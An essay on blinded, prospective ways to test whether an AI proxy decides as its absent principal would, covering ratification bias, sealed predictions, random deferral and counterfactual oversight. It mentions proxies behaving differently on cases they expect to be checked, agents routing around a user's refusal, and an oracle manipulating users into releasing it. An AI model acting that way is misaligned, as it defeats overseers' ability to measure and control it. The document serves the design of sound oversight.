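# Testing an AI proxy against an absent principal's wishes with blinded, prospective designs

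## Why approval after the fact is a weak test of a proxy

An AI proxy is a system that makes decisions for an absent person, called the principal, and is meant to decide as the principal would wish. Simple proxies already exist in online shopping. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) describes agents that complete purchases after people give them a payment method and a standing instruction such as "keep me stocked". In a survey of 25,590 people that the paper cites, 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own.

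The natural measure of a proxy's quality is its agreement rate, the share of cases in which its choice matches the principal's. To calculate it, a tester needs to know what the principal would have chosen in each case, but the principal wasn't there.

Suppose a principal goes away for 30 days and leaves a proxy in charge of her mail, purchases and appointments. By the time she returns, it has made 1,000 decisions. It turned down an invitation to speak at a conference, bought her nephew a telescope for his birthday, moved a dental appointment that clashed with a school meeting, and left several hundred emails unanswered. The obvious way to check its work is to show her the log and ask which decisions she approves. Approval given after seeing what the proxy did is called ratification. It takes little effort, and the principal seems to be the right person to judge, since the wishes in question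 are hers.

If she approves 940 of the proxy's 1,000 decisions, it doesn't follow that the proxy decided as she wished 94% of the time. The reason has had a name in medicine for years.

### Incorporation bias

Researchers evaluate a medical test, called the index test, by comparing its results with those of a better or more established method, called the reference standard. Incorporation bias arises when the result of the index test helps to form the reference standard. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, give the example of a study that measured how well X-rays and CT scans detect failure in shunts, the tubes that drain excess fluid from around the brain. The researchers used the surgeons' decision to operate as the reference standard. But the surgeons had looked at the images before deciding, so their decisions were bound to agree with the images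 to some extent, whether or not the images were accurate. Pavlou and colleagues accept that the researchers had no independent standard to use, but the accuracy figures were still liable to be too high.

Ratification has the same structure. The proxy's decision is the index test, and the principal's wish is the reference standard, but she expresses that wish by approving or rejecting the proxy's decision after seeing it. The log contains no answer she reached from the invitation or the nephew's birthday alone. She also knows the outcome. The telescope has arrived, the boy likes it, and sending it back would be a nuisance.

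Some algebra shows how much information this destroys. Let *a* be the true agreement rate, and let *q* be the share of mismatches that the principal approves anyway once she sees them. If she approves every match, her approval rate is

*a* + (1 − *a*)*q*.

An approval rate of 94% fits a proxy that matches her wishes in 90% of cases, if she accepts 40% of the mismatches. It fits equally well a proxy that matches them in 70% of cases, if she accepts 80% of the mismatches, or in only 40%, if she accepts 90%. The approval rate therefore can't establish how often the proxy matches her wishes without an estimate of *q*, the share of mismatches she accepts. Some experimental evidence indicates how large *q* is likely to be.

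### What happens when people see the answer first

The most direct evidence comes from text annotation, which means labelling passages of text. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment with 410 paid annotators and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. The main material was 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Annotators labelled each excerpt with themes from a fixed list, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

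One group worked unaided. Other groups saw labels that OpenAI's GPT-4 had already produced for the same excerpts. Some people saw these as plain suggestions, some as suggestions marked as coming from an AI, and some as options already highlighted on the screen. They were all free to ignore the labels.

The annotators' majority decisions overlapped with 40% of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided, and with 81% to 87% when they saw the labels first, depending on how the screen presented them. When all five annotators had to agree, the overlap was 8% unaided and 28% to 38% with the labels shown.

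Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against the human labels, as a developer might with such data. They used the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's labels that the humans also chose) and recall (the share of the humans' labels that the model also chose). It equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) and runs from 0 to 1. If a model attaches a label to 30 excerpts, people attach it to 20, and 10 excerpts get it from both, then precision is one third, recall is one half and F1 is 0.4. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked unaided and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its plain suggestions.

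GPT-4's score rose only because the standard changed. Both gradings used the same labels, produced in a single run. When Schroeder and colleagues repeated the exercise with labels from Meta's Llama 3.1, its score rose about as much, from 0.44 to 0.79. The content of the annotators' answers also shifted. Unaided annotators found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts, while those who had read GPT-4's suggestions found it in 19.

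With *a* at 40%, the formula above and the overlap figures give a *q* between 68% and 78%. This is only a rough guide, because it compares different groups of people and uses majority votes rather than one person's decisions. But with *q* in that range, two proxies whose true agreement rates differ by 30 points would differ by only six to ten points in approval, so a principal could easily miss the difference between a good proxy and a mediocre one.

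She might not feel that anything was wrong, either. The annotators who saw suggestions took at least as long as the others, and in the New York experiments they reported more confidence in their answers. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the others, so they don't seem to have stopped paying attention.

A second experiment bears on what it means when a principal raises no objection. Choice blindness is the failure to notice that the option you chose has been swapped for one you rejected. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested for it in the kind of comparison that companies use to train language models. Fifty people each read 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better response in each. In four trials, less than a second after the choice, Wu showed participants the response they had *rejected*, described it as the one they had chosen, and asked them to justify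 it. Participants objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none.

The 9% should be interpreted with care because it counts only explicit objections. In about a third of swapped trials, people gave reasons that fitted the response they had originally chosen, so some memory of the choice survived. But in 21% of swapped trials, they praised features of the response they had just rejected. Wu's participants were also asked to explain a choice, not to say whether they approved of it. Even so, the result makes silence hard to interpret, since some people defended the alternative despite having made a choice themselves. The returning principal never made a choice about the telescope, so she has no memory of one that the proxy's decision could contradict.

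### From paid annotators to one's own affairs

Neither experiment involved people judging decisions about their own lives. A paid annotator has no stake in how a stranger's remark about vaccines gets labelled, and may have no settled view on it. Schroeder and colleagues say that crowdworkers may be unusually open to influence, and that people with a relationship to the material might resist it more. Earlier choice-blindness experiments cited in Wu's paper also suggest this. Participants in those experiments, which tested their own moral and political attitudes, caught between 33% and 50% of the swaps, well above 9%. They still missed at least half, even though they presumably had settled views on those subjects.

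The study closest to the case of a principal and her proxy is a small one by Fell (2026), *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*. Twelve people in the UK each helped to build an AI agent to represent their preferences about home energy, correcting its description of them and watching it answer test questions. Afterwards, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. Fell also gave the people and their agents the same new scenarios separately. Agreement ranged from almost none for some participants to full agreement on direction for others. On a proposal to slow the charging of electric cars when renewable power runs short, whenever a person and their agent disagreed about direction, the agent was in favour and the person was against.

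Twelve people are too few to establish a rate, and Fell doesn't claim one. Few people hold firm opinions about home energy, so some of the mismatch is probably ordinary wavering. Still, most participants were satisfied with agents that spoke for them, even though the agents' answers to new questions often differed from their own.

A real principal may also be a more lenient judge than a paid annotator. She probably trusts AI more, since few people let an agent buy things unsupervised and those who do are likely to be the more trusting ones. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people checking AI-filled entries in tables of emissions data, a task with right and wrong answers, and found that those who liked AI more left more of its errors uncorrected. She also has many decisions to review. At one minute each, the log of 1,000 would take her almost 17 hours. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which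 draws on interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey, found that how closely they monitor their agents depends on time and fatigue, as well as on how risky the task feels and how much they trust the agent.

Figures from agent developers are consistent with this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the whole plans it presents for approval. Users give these approvals before the action, not after it, most of the permission requests probably concern harmless routine commands, and Anthropic published the numbers while arguing for fewer such requests. Still, the gap between 3% and 39% suggests that rejection rates depend heavily on what people are asked to review and how often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software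 development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let about 20% of their sessions run with every action approved automatically.

None of these studies measured *q* for a person reviewing a month of her own affairs, so I can only guess at it. Where she has a firm rule, such as never accepting a meeting before nine, *q* is probably lower than it was among annotators. I see little reason to expect it to be much lower for close calls, which are where she most needs to know how the proxy behaves.

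### The case for ratification

A serious argument for ratification is that the proxy may find an option the principal would have missed. For example, a principal might send her nephew a book token every year. Her proxy reads her old messages, sees that he has taken up astronomy, and buys him a telescope instead. She is delighted. A test that scores this decision as an error because it differs from what she would have done seems to penalise the proxy for doing its job well. On this view, her considered approval, given with all the facts, is a better guide to her wishes than what she would have chosen in a hurry.

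In Fell's interviews, four of the 12 participants described an answer from their agent as "better", and some changed their minds because of it. One man had opposed automatic control of his appliances, but on reading his agent's response he realised that he objected only to other people having the control. It would be odd to treat his earlier answer as the true one.

The defence does establish, though, that approval measures whether a decision was acceptable, rather than whether the principal would have made it. Fell separates an agent that acts *for* a person, which succeeds if the person feels well served, from one that stands in *as* the person, which succeeds if it does what they would have done. Approval tests the first kind of success. For most decisions many options are acceptable, and the principal might have been content with any of a dozen presents. Her approval of the telescope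 shows that the proxy chose an acceptable present, but it gives almost no evidence about whether the proxy can predict her choice. Prediction matters most when few options are acceptable and a mistake is hard to reverse, as with the reply to an estranged relative or the sale of a car.

A proxy can influence approval, even when approval is used only to measure acceptability. Another of Fell's participants wanted a discounted energy tariff for poorer households to depend on the time of day, partly to discourage people from sitting in front of the television. The participant's agent pointed out how hard it can be for such households to shift their demand. The participant then changed position and said the agent had captured "everything that I would want". The participant's thinking may have really improved, or the participant may have wanted to look like a kinder person. Approval after the fact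 doesn't show which, and a proxy that is good at justification could win approval in either case.

Disapproval is more informative than approval. If the principal says no when everything about the situation inclines her to say yes, something has probably gone wrong, though a bad outcome can make her reject a decision she would have made herself. It makes sense to collect her objections and act on them, as long as nobody treats the share of decisions she didn't object to as the proxy's accuracy.

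### What a blinded, prospective test requires

A test of prediction needs an answer from the principal that the proxy has not influenced. She therefore has to make a blinded decision, one made without knowing the proxy's choice or its consequences. Hiding the log from her is not enough if she can see the result, such as a telescope standing in the hall. The same difficulty affects attempts to check predictions made for patients who later recover. The tester also freezes a case file of the information available when the proxy decided, so that she can decide from the same information, without anything learned since. The proxy, in turn, has to choose without seeing her answer, because otherwise it would not be predicting it.

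The test must also be prospective, meaning that the tester fixes the cases, the rules and the scoring before anyone knows the answers. Suppose the principal would have spent up to £60 on the present and the proxy spent £65. A tester who decides after seeing the results whether that counts as a match can raise or lower the agreement rate, even without dishonest intent. Medical researchers often make this mistake. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis*, a review of 18 studies of a blood test for infection in newborn babies, found that 16 included cut-off values chosen after the fact. Only two reported whether the people reading one test knew the result of the other. The cases also need to be chosen in advance, because a score based only on the decisions that the principal happens to look at suffers from partial verification bias.

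Three designs meet these requirements, and they differ mainly in when the principal answers. With sealed predictions, she records before leaving what she would want in a number of described cases, and the tester hides her answers from the proxy. With random deferral, some of the decisions that come up during her absence are randomly selected and sent to her, and she makes them without knowing what the proxy would have done. With held-out cases, she decides a set of cases from their files without seeing the proxy's choices. These cases are used only for scoring, and the proxy never receives her answers.

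## Before leaving: recording sealed predictions

Before she leaves, the principal describes cases that might arise and records a sealed prediction of what she would want in each. If one does arise while she is away, the tester compares the proxy's decision with her prediction. Nobody has to contact her then, and because she answers first, the proxy's decision can't influence her.

This record closely resembles an advance directive, a medical document in which people state what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. Most of the evidence on how well such records work comes from research on advance directives.

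### Writing the scenarios

Suppose the principal who is leaving for 30 days spends an afternoon writing 60 scenarios. Each describes a decision that could plausibly come up and lists the options. For example, a former colleague asks her to read a book manuscript, unpaid, by the end of the month, and she can accept, decline or ask for more time.

Sealed predictions are less useful if they cover only dramatic or obvious cases, though those are the tempting ones to record. Doctors seem to favor the same kinds of cases when they discuss directives with patients. According to California Healthline's *ADVANCE DIRECTIVES*, a study of such conversations concluded that discussing only dire or reversible illnesses leaves doctors and families no better off in the more common, less clear-cut cases. All of the patients nonetheless said their doctors had done a good job. In the principal's inbox, the equivalent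 of a dire illness is an email from an obvious fraudster. Any proxy will handle it correctly, so a record full of such cases would produce a high score without showing much about how the proxy would handle the manuscript.

Realistic detail probably helps too. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on dementia care, lists a small study of surrogates, the people who decide for patients who can't. Every surrogate who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia correctly predicted their own patient's wishes, compared with a third of those who only heard a description of the condition. The study had only 14 patient-surrogate pairs, far too few to trust the size of the difference. Still, a mock email with a sender, a price and a date is likely to get a truer answer than a one-line summary.

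The principal records her choice for each scenario and her confidence, which is the percentage chance that she would make that choice if the case arose. The confidence figures identify the close calls before anyone knows how the proxy handled them.

### Dividing guidance from test items

Her 60 answers would be useful for both instructing the proxy and testing it, but no single answer can serve both purposes. Once the proxy has read her answer about the manuscript, a matching decision shows only that it can follow an instruction. So she splits the scenarios at random, gives 30 to the proxy with her answers as guidance, and seals the other 30 as test items.

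The draw should come after she has answered all 60 cases, so that she takes the same care over each, and it should be random. If she chose the guidance cases herself, she would probably pick the ones that worried her most, and the sealed cases would be easier than those the proxy will face on the job. With a random draw, the two halves differ only by chance, so the score on the sealed half estimates how well the proxy handles cases of this kind when it has her answers to 30 others.

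There are two exceptions. Nearly identical scenarios should go into the same half, because otherwise the proxy could work out the sealed answer from the guidance. When a wrong decision would do serious harm, such as when her father goes into hospital, the proxy should have her instructions. She takes these high-stakes scenarios out before the draw, so the score doesn't cover them.

### Lodging the seal

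If the principal is the only person who will use the score, she can print the 30 answers and leave them with a neighbour. If other people have to rely on it, such as an employer deciding whether the proxy may write to clients, she needs stronger evidence that nobody rewrote the answers after seeing what the proxy did.

A hash commitment supplies it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called its hash. Anyone with the file can calculate the hash in a moment, but there is no practical way to work back from the hash to the file, and changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash. *Is there a convenient way to make “sealed” predictions?*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, sets out a procedure that the principal could follow like this:

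1. She saves the sealed scenarios, with her choices and confidence figures, as a file *M*.
2. Her computer generates a random string *R* of about 100 characters.
3. She calculates *H* = SHA-256(*M*‖*R*), where SHA-256 is a standard hash function and ‖ means that *R* follows directly after *M*.
4. She gives *H* to someone who will record the date, and keeps *M* and *R* where the proxy can't reach them.
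5. When she returns, she hands over *M* and *R*. The tester repeats the calculation and checks that the result is *H*.

The random string prevents guessing. *Not concealing*, a page of Brown University course notes, gives the example of a secret that is either 0 or 1. Anyone who receives the hash without the random string can hash both values and see which one matches. Thirty yes-or-no answers are not much safer, because an ordinary computer can try all 2³⁰ combinations (about 1.07 billion) in minutes. Adding 100 random characters makes the number of possibilities far too large for any computer to search.

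The choice of hash function also matters. In November 2007, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007), in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, published the hash of a document that they said correctly named the next president. They had prepared 12 documents with the same hash, each naming a different winner, including Barack Obama and John McCain, so after the election they could have produced whichever was right. They did this to expose the weaknesses in MD5, an older hash function, that make the trick possible. NIST (2022), the American standards institute, advises federal agencies to use the SHA-2 or SHA-3 families of hash functions, and SHA-256 belongs to SHA-2.

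To date the file, she can use a time-stamping service. The internet standard *RFC 3161* (Adams et al., 2001) describes how a trusted third party certifies that a file existed before a given time. She should send the service only the hash, because an outsider can intercept a document on its way there, and the service can read it indefinitely afterwards (Haber, 1991).

Sealing each answer separately, with its own random string, lets the principal open the answers to scenarios that arose and keep the rest sealed for her next absence, provided they haven't gone out of date.

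### What the seal leaves unproven

A matching hash proves that the record existed on the recorded date and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the proxy never learned its contents. That is a serious gap here, because this proxy runs the principal's mail and can probably open her documents. If she drafts the scenarios in an online file, emails them to herself or asks the same assistant to improve the wording, the test will be invalid even though the hash still matches.

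An outside service may not solve the problem. In *Sealed Predictions*, George describes a free website that hashes predictions and reveals them on a set date. The server receives each prediction in plain text before sealing it, as does an OpenAI moderation tool, and George admits he can decrypt the predictions early. Paper or a computer that the proxy can't access is safer.

The hash also doesn't prove that only one record exists. Scientists have the same problem with preregistration, which means lodging a research plan before collecting the data. *How to Crack Pre-registration* (Yamada, 2018) uses the term "overissuing" for registering many nearly identical experiments and reporting only the ones that succeed. Similarly, a developer who wanted a flattering score could lodge ten different answer sheets, each with a genuine hash, and later open only the one that best fitted the proxy's decisions.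 George's site forbids users to delete predictions for this reason, but that doesn't stop them from lodging other records elsewhere. A better safeguard is for the tester to name in advance one place where the record must be lodged, and to count only the first record that arrives there.

### Fixing the scoring rule

Someone still has to decide whether a real case is the one described in the scenario, and then whether the proxy's choice matches the principal's. Either judgment can bias the score.

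Real cases rarely match a description exactly. The manuscript request might come from a friend rather than a colleague, or offer a small fee. She should therefore list, beside each scenario, the conditions that must hold for it to count as having arisen. The person who applies these conditions should see the case files but not her answers or the proxy's choices. Otherwise, they are likely to exclude cases where the two disagree by deciding that the scenario never arose. She also has to specify how to handle a scenario that arises more than once (counting only the first is simplest) and a case that the proxy escalates, meaning that it asks her instead of deciding.

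For the second judgment, she defines what counts as a match in each scenario. For example, if she would decline the manuscript, she decides whether a proxy that asks for two more weeks matches her. Either answer is defensible if she chooses it beforehand. She lodges the finished rule the same way as the record.

Experience with preregistration suggests that people leave such rules too loose. *Big little lies*, a survey of ways to manipulate statistical results, reports that researchers' plans are often vague and that researchers sometimes change the analysis later without saying so. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* compared 53 plans written on a form with detailed instructions to 53 written on a form with little guidance. The detailed form left researchers less room to make convenient choices later, but neither form eliminated that room. For the principal, the equivalent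 of the detailed form is a line for each scenario that states its conditions and the acceptable answers.

### Twelve cases out of thirty

During the month, 12 of the 30 sealed scenarios arise. The proxy's choice matches the principal's record in 10 of them (83%).

Twelve cases are few, and the result needs a margin of error. The usual textbook formula gives a 95% interval of 62% to 104%, which is impossible at the upper end. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed share *p* in *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

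[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *p* = 10/12 and *n* = 12, that gives about 55% to 95%, so the proxy may be excellent or may be wrong almost half the time. Even this range is valid only if the 12 cases are a fair sample of the decisions she cares about, and the cases she foresaw may be easier than the rest.

Her confidence figures show whether the proxy's errors fall on answers she was less sure of. Suppose she had put seven of the 12 answers at 95% and five at 70%, and the proxy matched all seven of the first group and three of the second. Both misses would then be among her less certain answers. Two misses among the seven would be more worrying, although the score would still be 10 out of 12.

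The tester could get a larger sample by putting all 30 scenarios to the proxy as hypothetical questions. If it matched 25 of them, the rate would again be 83%, but the interval would narrow to about 66% to 93%. She wouldn't have to wait for scenarios to arise or argue over which ones had. She could also run this test before she leaves, while she can still decide not to use the proxy. Fell's study of home-energy agents compared people with their agents in a similar way.

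However, it measures only how the proxy answers a tidy hypothetical question about her, and a proxy could answer that correctly but still get the real case wrong. On the day, the request for a manuscript review might sit in the middle of a long email thread, and the proxy would have to notice that there was a decision to make, find out whether she was free that month and write the reply.

Both tests can use the same record. Once the principal is back, the tester puts all 30 scenarios to a copy of the proxy that has no access to the month's decisions or to her answers. Asking earlier could alert the proxy to the scenarios. For the 12 that arose, the tester then has both a hypothetical answer and a real decision from the proxy. If the two agree in 11 cases, the proxy's answers to the other 18 deserve some weight. If they agree in only seven, the hypothetical score is a poor guide to the proxy's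 conduct.

### How well the principal predicts herself

The sealed record, which has so far served as the correct answer, is itself a forecast made from a short description. The principal might have chosen differently when the case arose.

Sudore and Fried, two physicians, criticize advance directives for collecting "premature decisions based on incomplete information". They think planning should instead prepare patients and families to decide when the time comes. A healthy person filling in a directive doesn't know what the illness will be like or what the doctors will say about the chances of recovery. The principal's situation is less serious, but she too answers without knowing how busy the month will be or how nicely the colleague will ask.

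Researchers who study directives can't easily measure how often such forecasts fail. Nobody can find out what treatment patients want while they are incapacitated, so most studies compare a surrogate's prediction with the patient's answer to a hypothetical question (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*). These studies call a surrogate "accurate" if the prediction matches the patient's own forecast.

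Because the principal, unlike the patient, comes back, the tester can give her the case file for each of the 12 scenarios that arose and ask for a blinded decision, keeping her own sealed answer hidden from her too. The tester can then also use the record to score her forecasts against her later decisions.

Suppose each case had two options, and her sealed forecast matches her later decision in nine of the 12. The proxy disagreed with her forecast in two cases, and she now sides with the proxy in one of them. In the ten cases where the proxy and the forecast agreed, her later decision matches both in eight. The proxy therefore also matches nine of her 12 decisions. Its score of 75% looks much better against her own accuracy, which was the same, than against 100%. Her stated confidence averaged about 85%, so she seems to have overestimated how well she could predict her own decisions, though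 12 cases are too few to establish that.

The comparison is slightly uneven. The proxy decided from the full case, while she forecast from a paragraph, so a good proxy ought to beat her. But she may remember some of her sealed answers and repeat them, which raises her score. Her preferences may also have changed.

When the forecast and the later decision differ, it isn't obvious which expresses her wish. She might write in advance that she wants to refuse all unpaid work, then read the colleague's friendly email and accept. Some would say her acceptance shows what she really wanted. Others would say she wrote the record because she knows she gives in to friendly emails, and that a proxy which accepts has repeated her mistake. The tester can't settle this from the data, but before she leaves, the principal can state for each kind of case whether the proxy should follow her resolutions or do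 what she would end up doing. If she doesn't, the tester should report both scores.

### What withholding guidance costs

The proxy never receives half of the principal's answers, so it may make worse decisions. How much worse depends on how much written guidance helps someone decide on another person's behalf.

The best-known trial, *Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto et al., 2001), found that directives did not significantly improve surrogates' predictions of patients' wishes. It recruited 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and their chosen surrogates, mostly spouses and children. The surrogates predicted whether the patient would want each of four life-sustaining treatments in nine illness scenarios. One group had no directive to consult. The other four groups first read a directive the patient had filled in, about either specific scenarios or general values, and some of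 them also discussed it with the patient. None of these four groups predicted significantly better than the group without a directive, in any scenario or for any treatment. However, where the patient had no earlier directive, discussion made the pairs feel that the surrogate understood the patient better.

Smaller trials are only slightly more encouraging. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* describes one in which discussing an older woman's values with her proxy made no significant difference in 27 of 30 situations. One or two significant differences would be expected by chance in 30 comparisons, so the other three are weak evidence of an effect. Martins, Sousa and colleagues (2022), in *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*, followed 58 patient-surrogate pairs in a Portuguese palliative care service.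 After a doctor led a discussion of the patient's directive, agreement rose on eight of 12 questions, compared with three of 12 in the control group, but the differences were not statistically significant. With 29 pairs in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

However, spouses and children already know a great deal about the patient, so a form may add little. Coppola et al. (2001), in *Accuracy of primary care and hospital-based physicians' predictions*, also tested doctors. Directives didn't improve the accuracy of the patients' own primary care doctors. Hospital doctors who had never met the patients made the least accurate predictions when they had no directive, but a directive about specific scenarios significantly improved their accuracy in some of those scenarios.

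A new proxy that has seen only a payment method and a list of contacts is like the hospital doctor. Withholding 30 answers from it could do real damage, so the principal might seal only 10 or 15 and accept a less precise score. A proxy with ten years of her correspondence is more like the spouse and probably loses less. The comparison between families and software is loose, since a language model may use written instructions more consistently than a worried husband does. If so, sealing does more harm than the Ditto trial suggests. The loss is temporary, because any sealed answer she opens at the end of the month can guide the proxy during her next absence.

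### The limits of foresight

The other main drawback, which changing the split can't reduce, is that the principal can seal answers only to cases she thought of. Shalowitz and colleagues observe that no directive, however detailed, gives clear instructions for every clinical situation, and Clayton and colleagues add that the standard legal forms miss many situations that arise in dementia. Those forms cover a fairly narrow subject, and doctors and lawyers have had decades to improve them, so a list written in an afternoon to cover someone's post, shopping and family will have larger gaps.

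The principal can cover more of the decisions that will arise if she bases her scenarios on records instead of imagination. A random sample of her decisions from the same month last year will include dull and awkward cases that nobody thinks to write down. But the proxy may be able to look up what she did, so she should change the details until the old answer no longer settles the new case. At three minutes each, 60 scenarios take three hours, and if only 12 of them arise, she spends 15 minutes for every real decision scored. If the month goes differently from last year, some decisions will still match no scenario, and the tester will have to get her answers to those after they arise.

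## During the absence: deferring a random sample of decisions

Random deferral sends the principal real decisions, so it can get her answers to cases that nobody foresaw. The proxy carries out her decision instead of its own, so she can't come across the consequences of its choice. Because her decision takes effect, she has more reason to think about it than she would in a hypothetical scenario.

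### From the proxy's choice to the principal's answer

Suppose the principal's choir writes to ask whether she can put up a visiting singer for three nights next month. The test then runs like this:

1. The proxy handles the request as usual and drafts a refusal. Before the reply goes out, a separate program that the proxy can't alter records the choice.
2. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the selection probability for this kind of case, say 0.05, the program holds the reply back. Otherwise the refusal goes out.
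3. If the draw selects the case, the program sends the principal the case file, which contains the choir's email, the earlier messages and her calendar as it stood when the proxy chose. It leaves out the draft.
4. She decides to accept.
5. The program compares the two answers under the matching rule she fixed before leaving, records a mismatch, and passes her acceptance to the proxy to send.

The case file can reveal the proxy's choice even without the draft. If the proxy writes a summary that begins "yet another request for a free room", the principal can guess what it chose. It is safer for the program to copy the original messages and list the options in random order.

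Whether the proxy complies with a refusal also needs checking. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that agents are designed to try another path when a user denies them permission. One practitioner refused several requests and couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit. If the principal turns down a purchase, someone should check that the proxy hasn't bought the same thing from another shop.

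### Why the draw comes second

If the draw came before the proxy chose, the proxy could know which decisions the principal was going to check. It could be careful with those and careless with the others, and its score would reveal nothing about the others. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because a proxy may work differently when it is writing down a choice for comparison than when it is about to send an email.

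Election auditors have the same problem. They check a machine count by comparing a random sample of paper ballots with the machine's records. *Assessing the accuracy of the Australian Senate count* (2022) explains that if the sample were predictable, malicious software could hide its errors in ballots that nobody was going to audit, so it recommends drawing the sample only after the batch has been processed. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) likewise recommends generating the random numbers after officials have published the result and the individual vote records. Drawing the sample last means auditors don't have to guess how someone might cheat. The proof in *MERGE* (2024), a paper on verifiable voting at remote locations, holds however an adversary distributes false records, provided the adversary commits to them before the draw.

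One draw can cover all of an election's records because they are produced within a short time, but the proxy makes its choices one at a time over 30 days, and each needs its own draw afterwards. A tester could instead fix the whole month's selections with a seed, a starting number from which a program calculates a sequence of random selections. But the proxy must never see the seed. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) raises a similar concern about Colorado, which sets one seed for the whole state in a public ceremony. Anyone who knew the seed before the order of the ballots was fixed might be able to arrange which ones the auditors would examine.

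Each case should also be selected independently, with the same 5% chance every time. If exactly one case were selected from every run of 20, the proxy could infer, once that case had come up, that the rest of the run would go unchecked. With independent selection, the total number of selected cases will vary.

If other people rely on the score, they may want proof that the tester didn't repeat the draw until it produced easy cases. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a method based on NIST's beacon, a public source of fresh random numbers. The tester publishes a statement *S*, waits for a later beacon value *R*, and uses Hash(*S*‖*R*) as the seed. *S* could contain the case number and a hash of the proxy's choice, protected by a random string as in a sealed prediction. The proxy commits to its choice before *R* is known, and anyone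 can recompute the seed later.

The principal may also want to make a particular decision herself because it worries her. She should be free to do so, but the case counts towards the score only if the random draw also selected it. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* has the same rule for ballots that auditors choose for other reasons.

### The human in the counterfactual loop

Random deferral grew out of a proposal for supervising AI systems that make too many decisions for a person to check. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described it in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. People usually discuss three arrangements: the system acts alone, it does what a human tells it, or it acts while a human watches and can override it. Christiano adds a fourth, in which the system has a very small probability of consulting a human before each action. Otherwise, it does what it predicts the human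 would have told it to do.

The system consults the human only when a biased coin comes up heads, which happens 0.001% of the time in Christiano's example. Because the system can't foresee the result, it has to predict in every case what the human would say if consulted. The occasional real consultation gives it something concrete to predict and data to learn from. Because consultations are rare, one person can oversee many machines and spend hours on a decision that a machine made in a second.

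*AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) describes a research project on this idea, for which the Future of Life Institute recommended a $50,000 grant. According to the project summary, incorrect predictions of the human operator are a source of harm. Random deferral measures how often a proxy makes such errors.

The principal needs to change two features of Christiano's proposal. The first is the 0.001% consultation rate. At that rate, a proxy that makes 1,000 decisions a month would consult her about once every eight years, so she needs a rate thousands of times higher. The second is that Christiano's system acts on its own prediction even when a decision is randomly selected for human feedback, which can arrive long afterwards. In live deferral, her answer replaces the proxy's choice.

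Christiano observes that when a system predicts people well, any failure comes either from a wrong prediction or from a mistake the human would have made too. Deferral detects only wrong predictions, so if the principal would have paid the same fraudulent invoice as the proxy, the test records a match.

A second essay, Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, connects the proposal to ordinary machine learning. People label a random subset of the cases that a system meets in use, chosen after the system has decided. If the system can't predict which cases they will choose, the labelled cases can't differ noticeably from the rest, so a system that behaves well on the labelled cases must behave well on the others. By the same reasoning, a tester can use the deferred cases to estimate how the proxy did on the rest. Christiano thinks a cryptographically secure random number generator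 would usually be overkill, and for a principal checking her own proxy, an ordinary generator that the proxy can't access should be enough.

Kumar also quotes Christiano on asking for feedback about a machine's "most interesting and informative decisions". Selecting decisions this way is good for teaching a proxy but makes its score unrepresentative, because the cases it learns most from are probably the ones it finds hardest. For the same reason, the cases a proxy escalates to the principal can't replace the random sample.

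### The counterfactual oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses a similar random draw to solve a different problem. An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions, but its answers may still affect the world. For example, if investors trust its forecast of a company's profit, the forecast can change the profit. An oracle rewarded for accuracy could exploit this, or manipulate its users into releasing it.

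Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally a random event, which they call an erasure, hides the answer from everyone. An automated system then waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. When no erasure occurs, people read the answer and the oracle gets nothing. If *F* is the quantity to predict and *o* is the oracle's answer, the reward is

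*R* = *I*<sub>E</sub> × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I*<sub>E</sub> is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. *S* is a proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives the highest expected score for reporting the true expected value of *F*. One example is −(*F* − *o*)². The oracle therefore does best by reporting what *F* would be, on average, if nobody read the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the forecast, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. When people did see it, a company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if people saw a forecast of 6. The network learned only from the hidden forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero, but its error on the published forecasts did not, because publishing them changed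 the profits.

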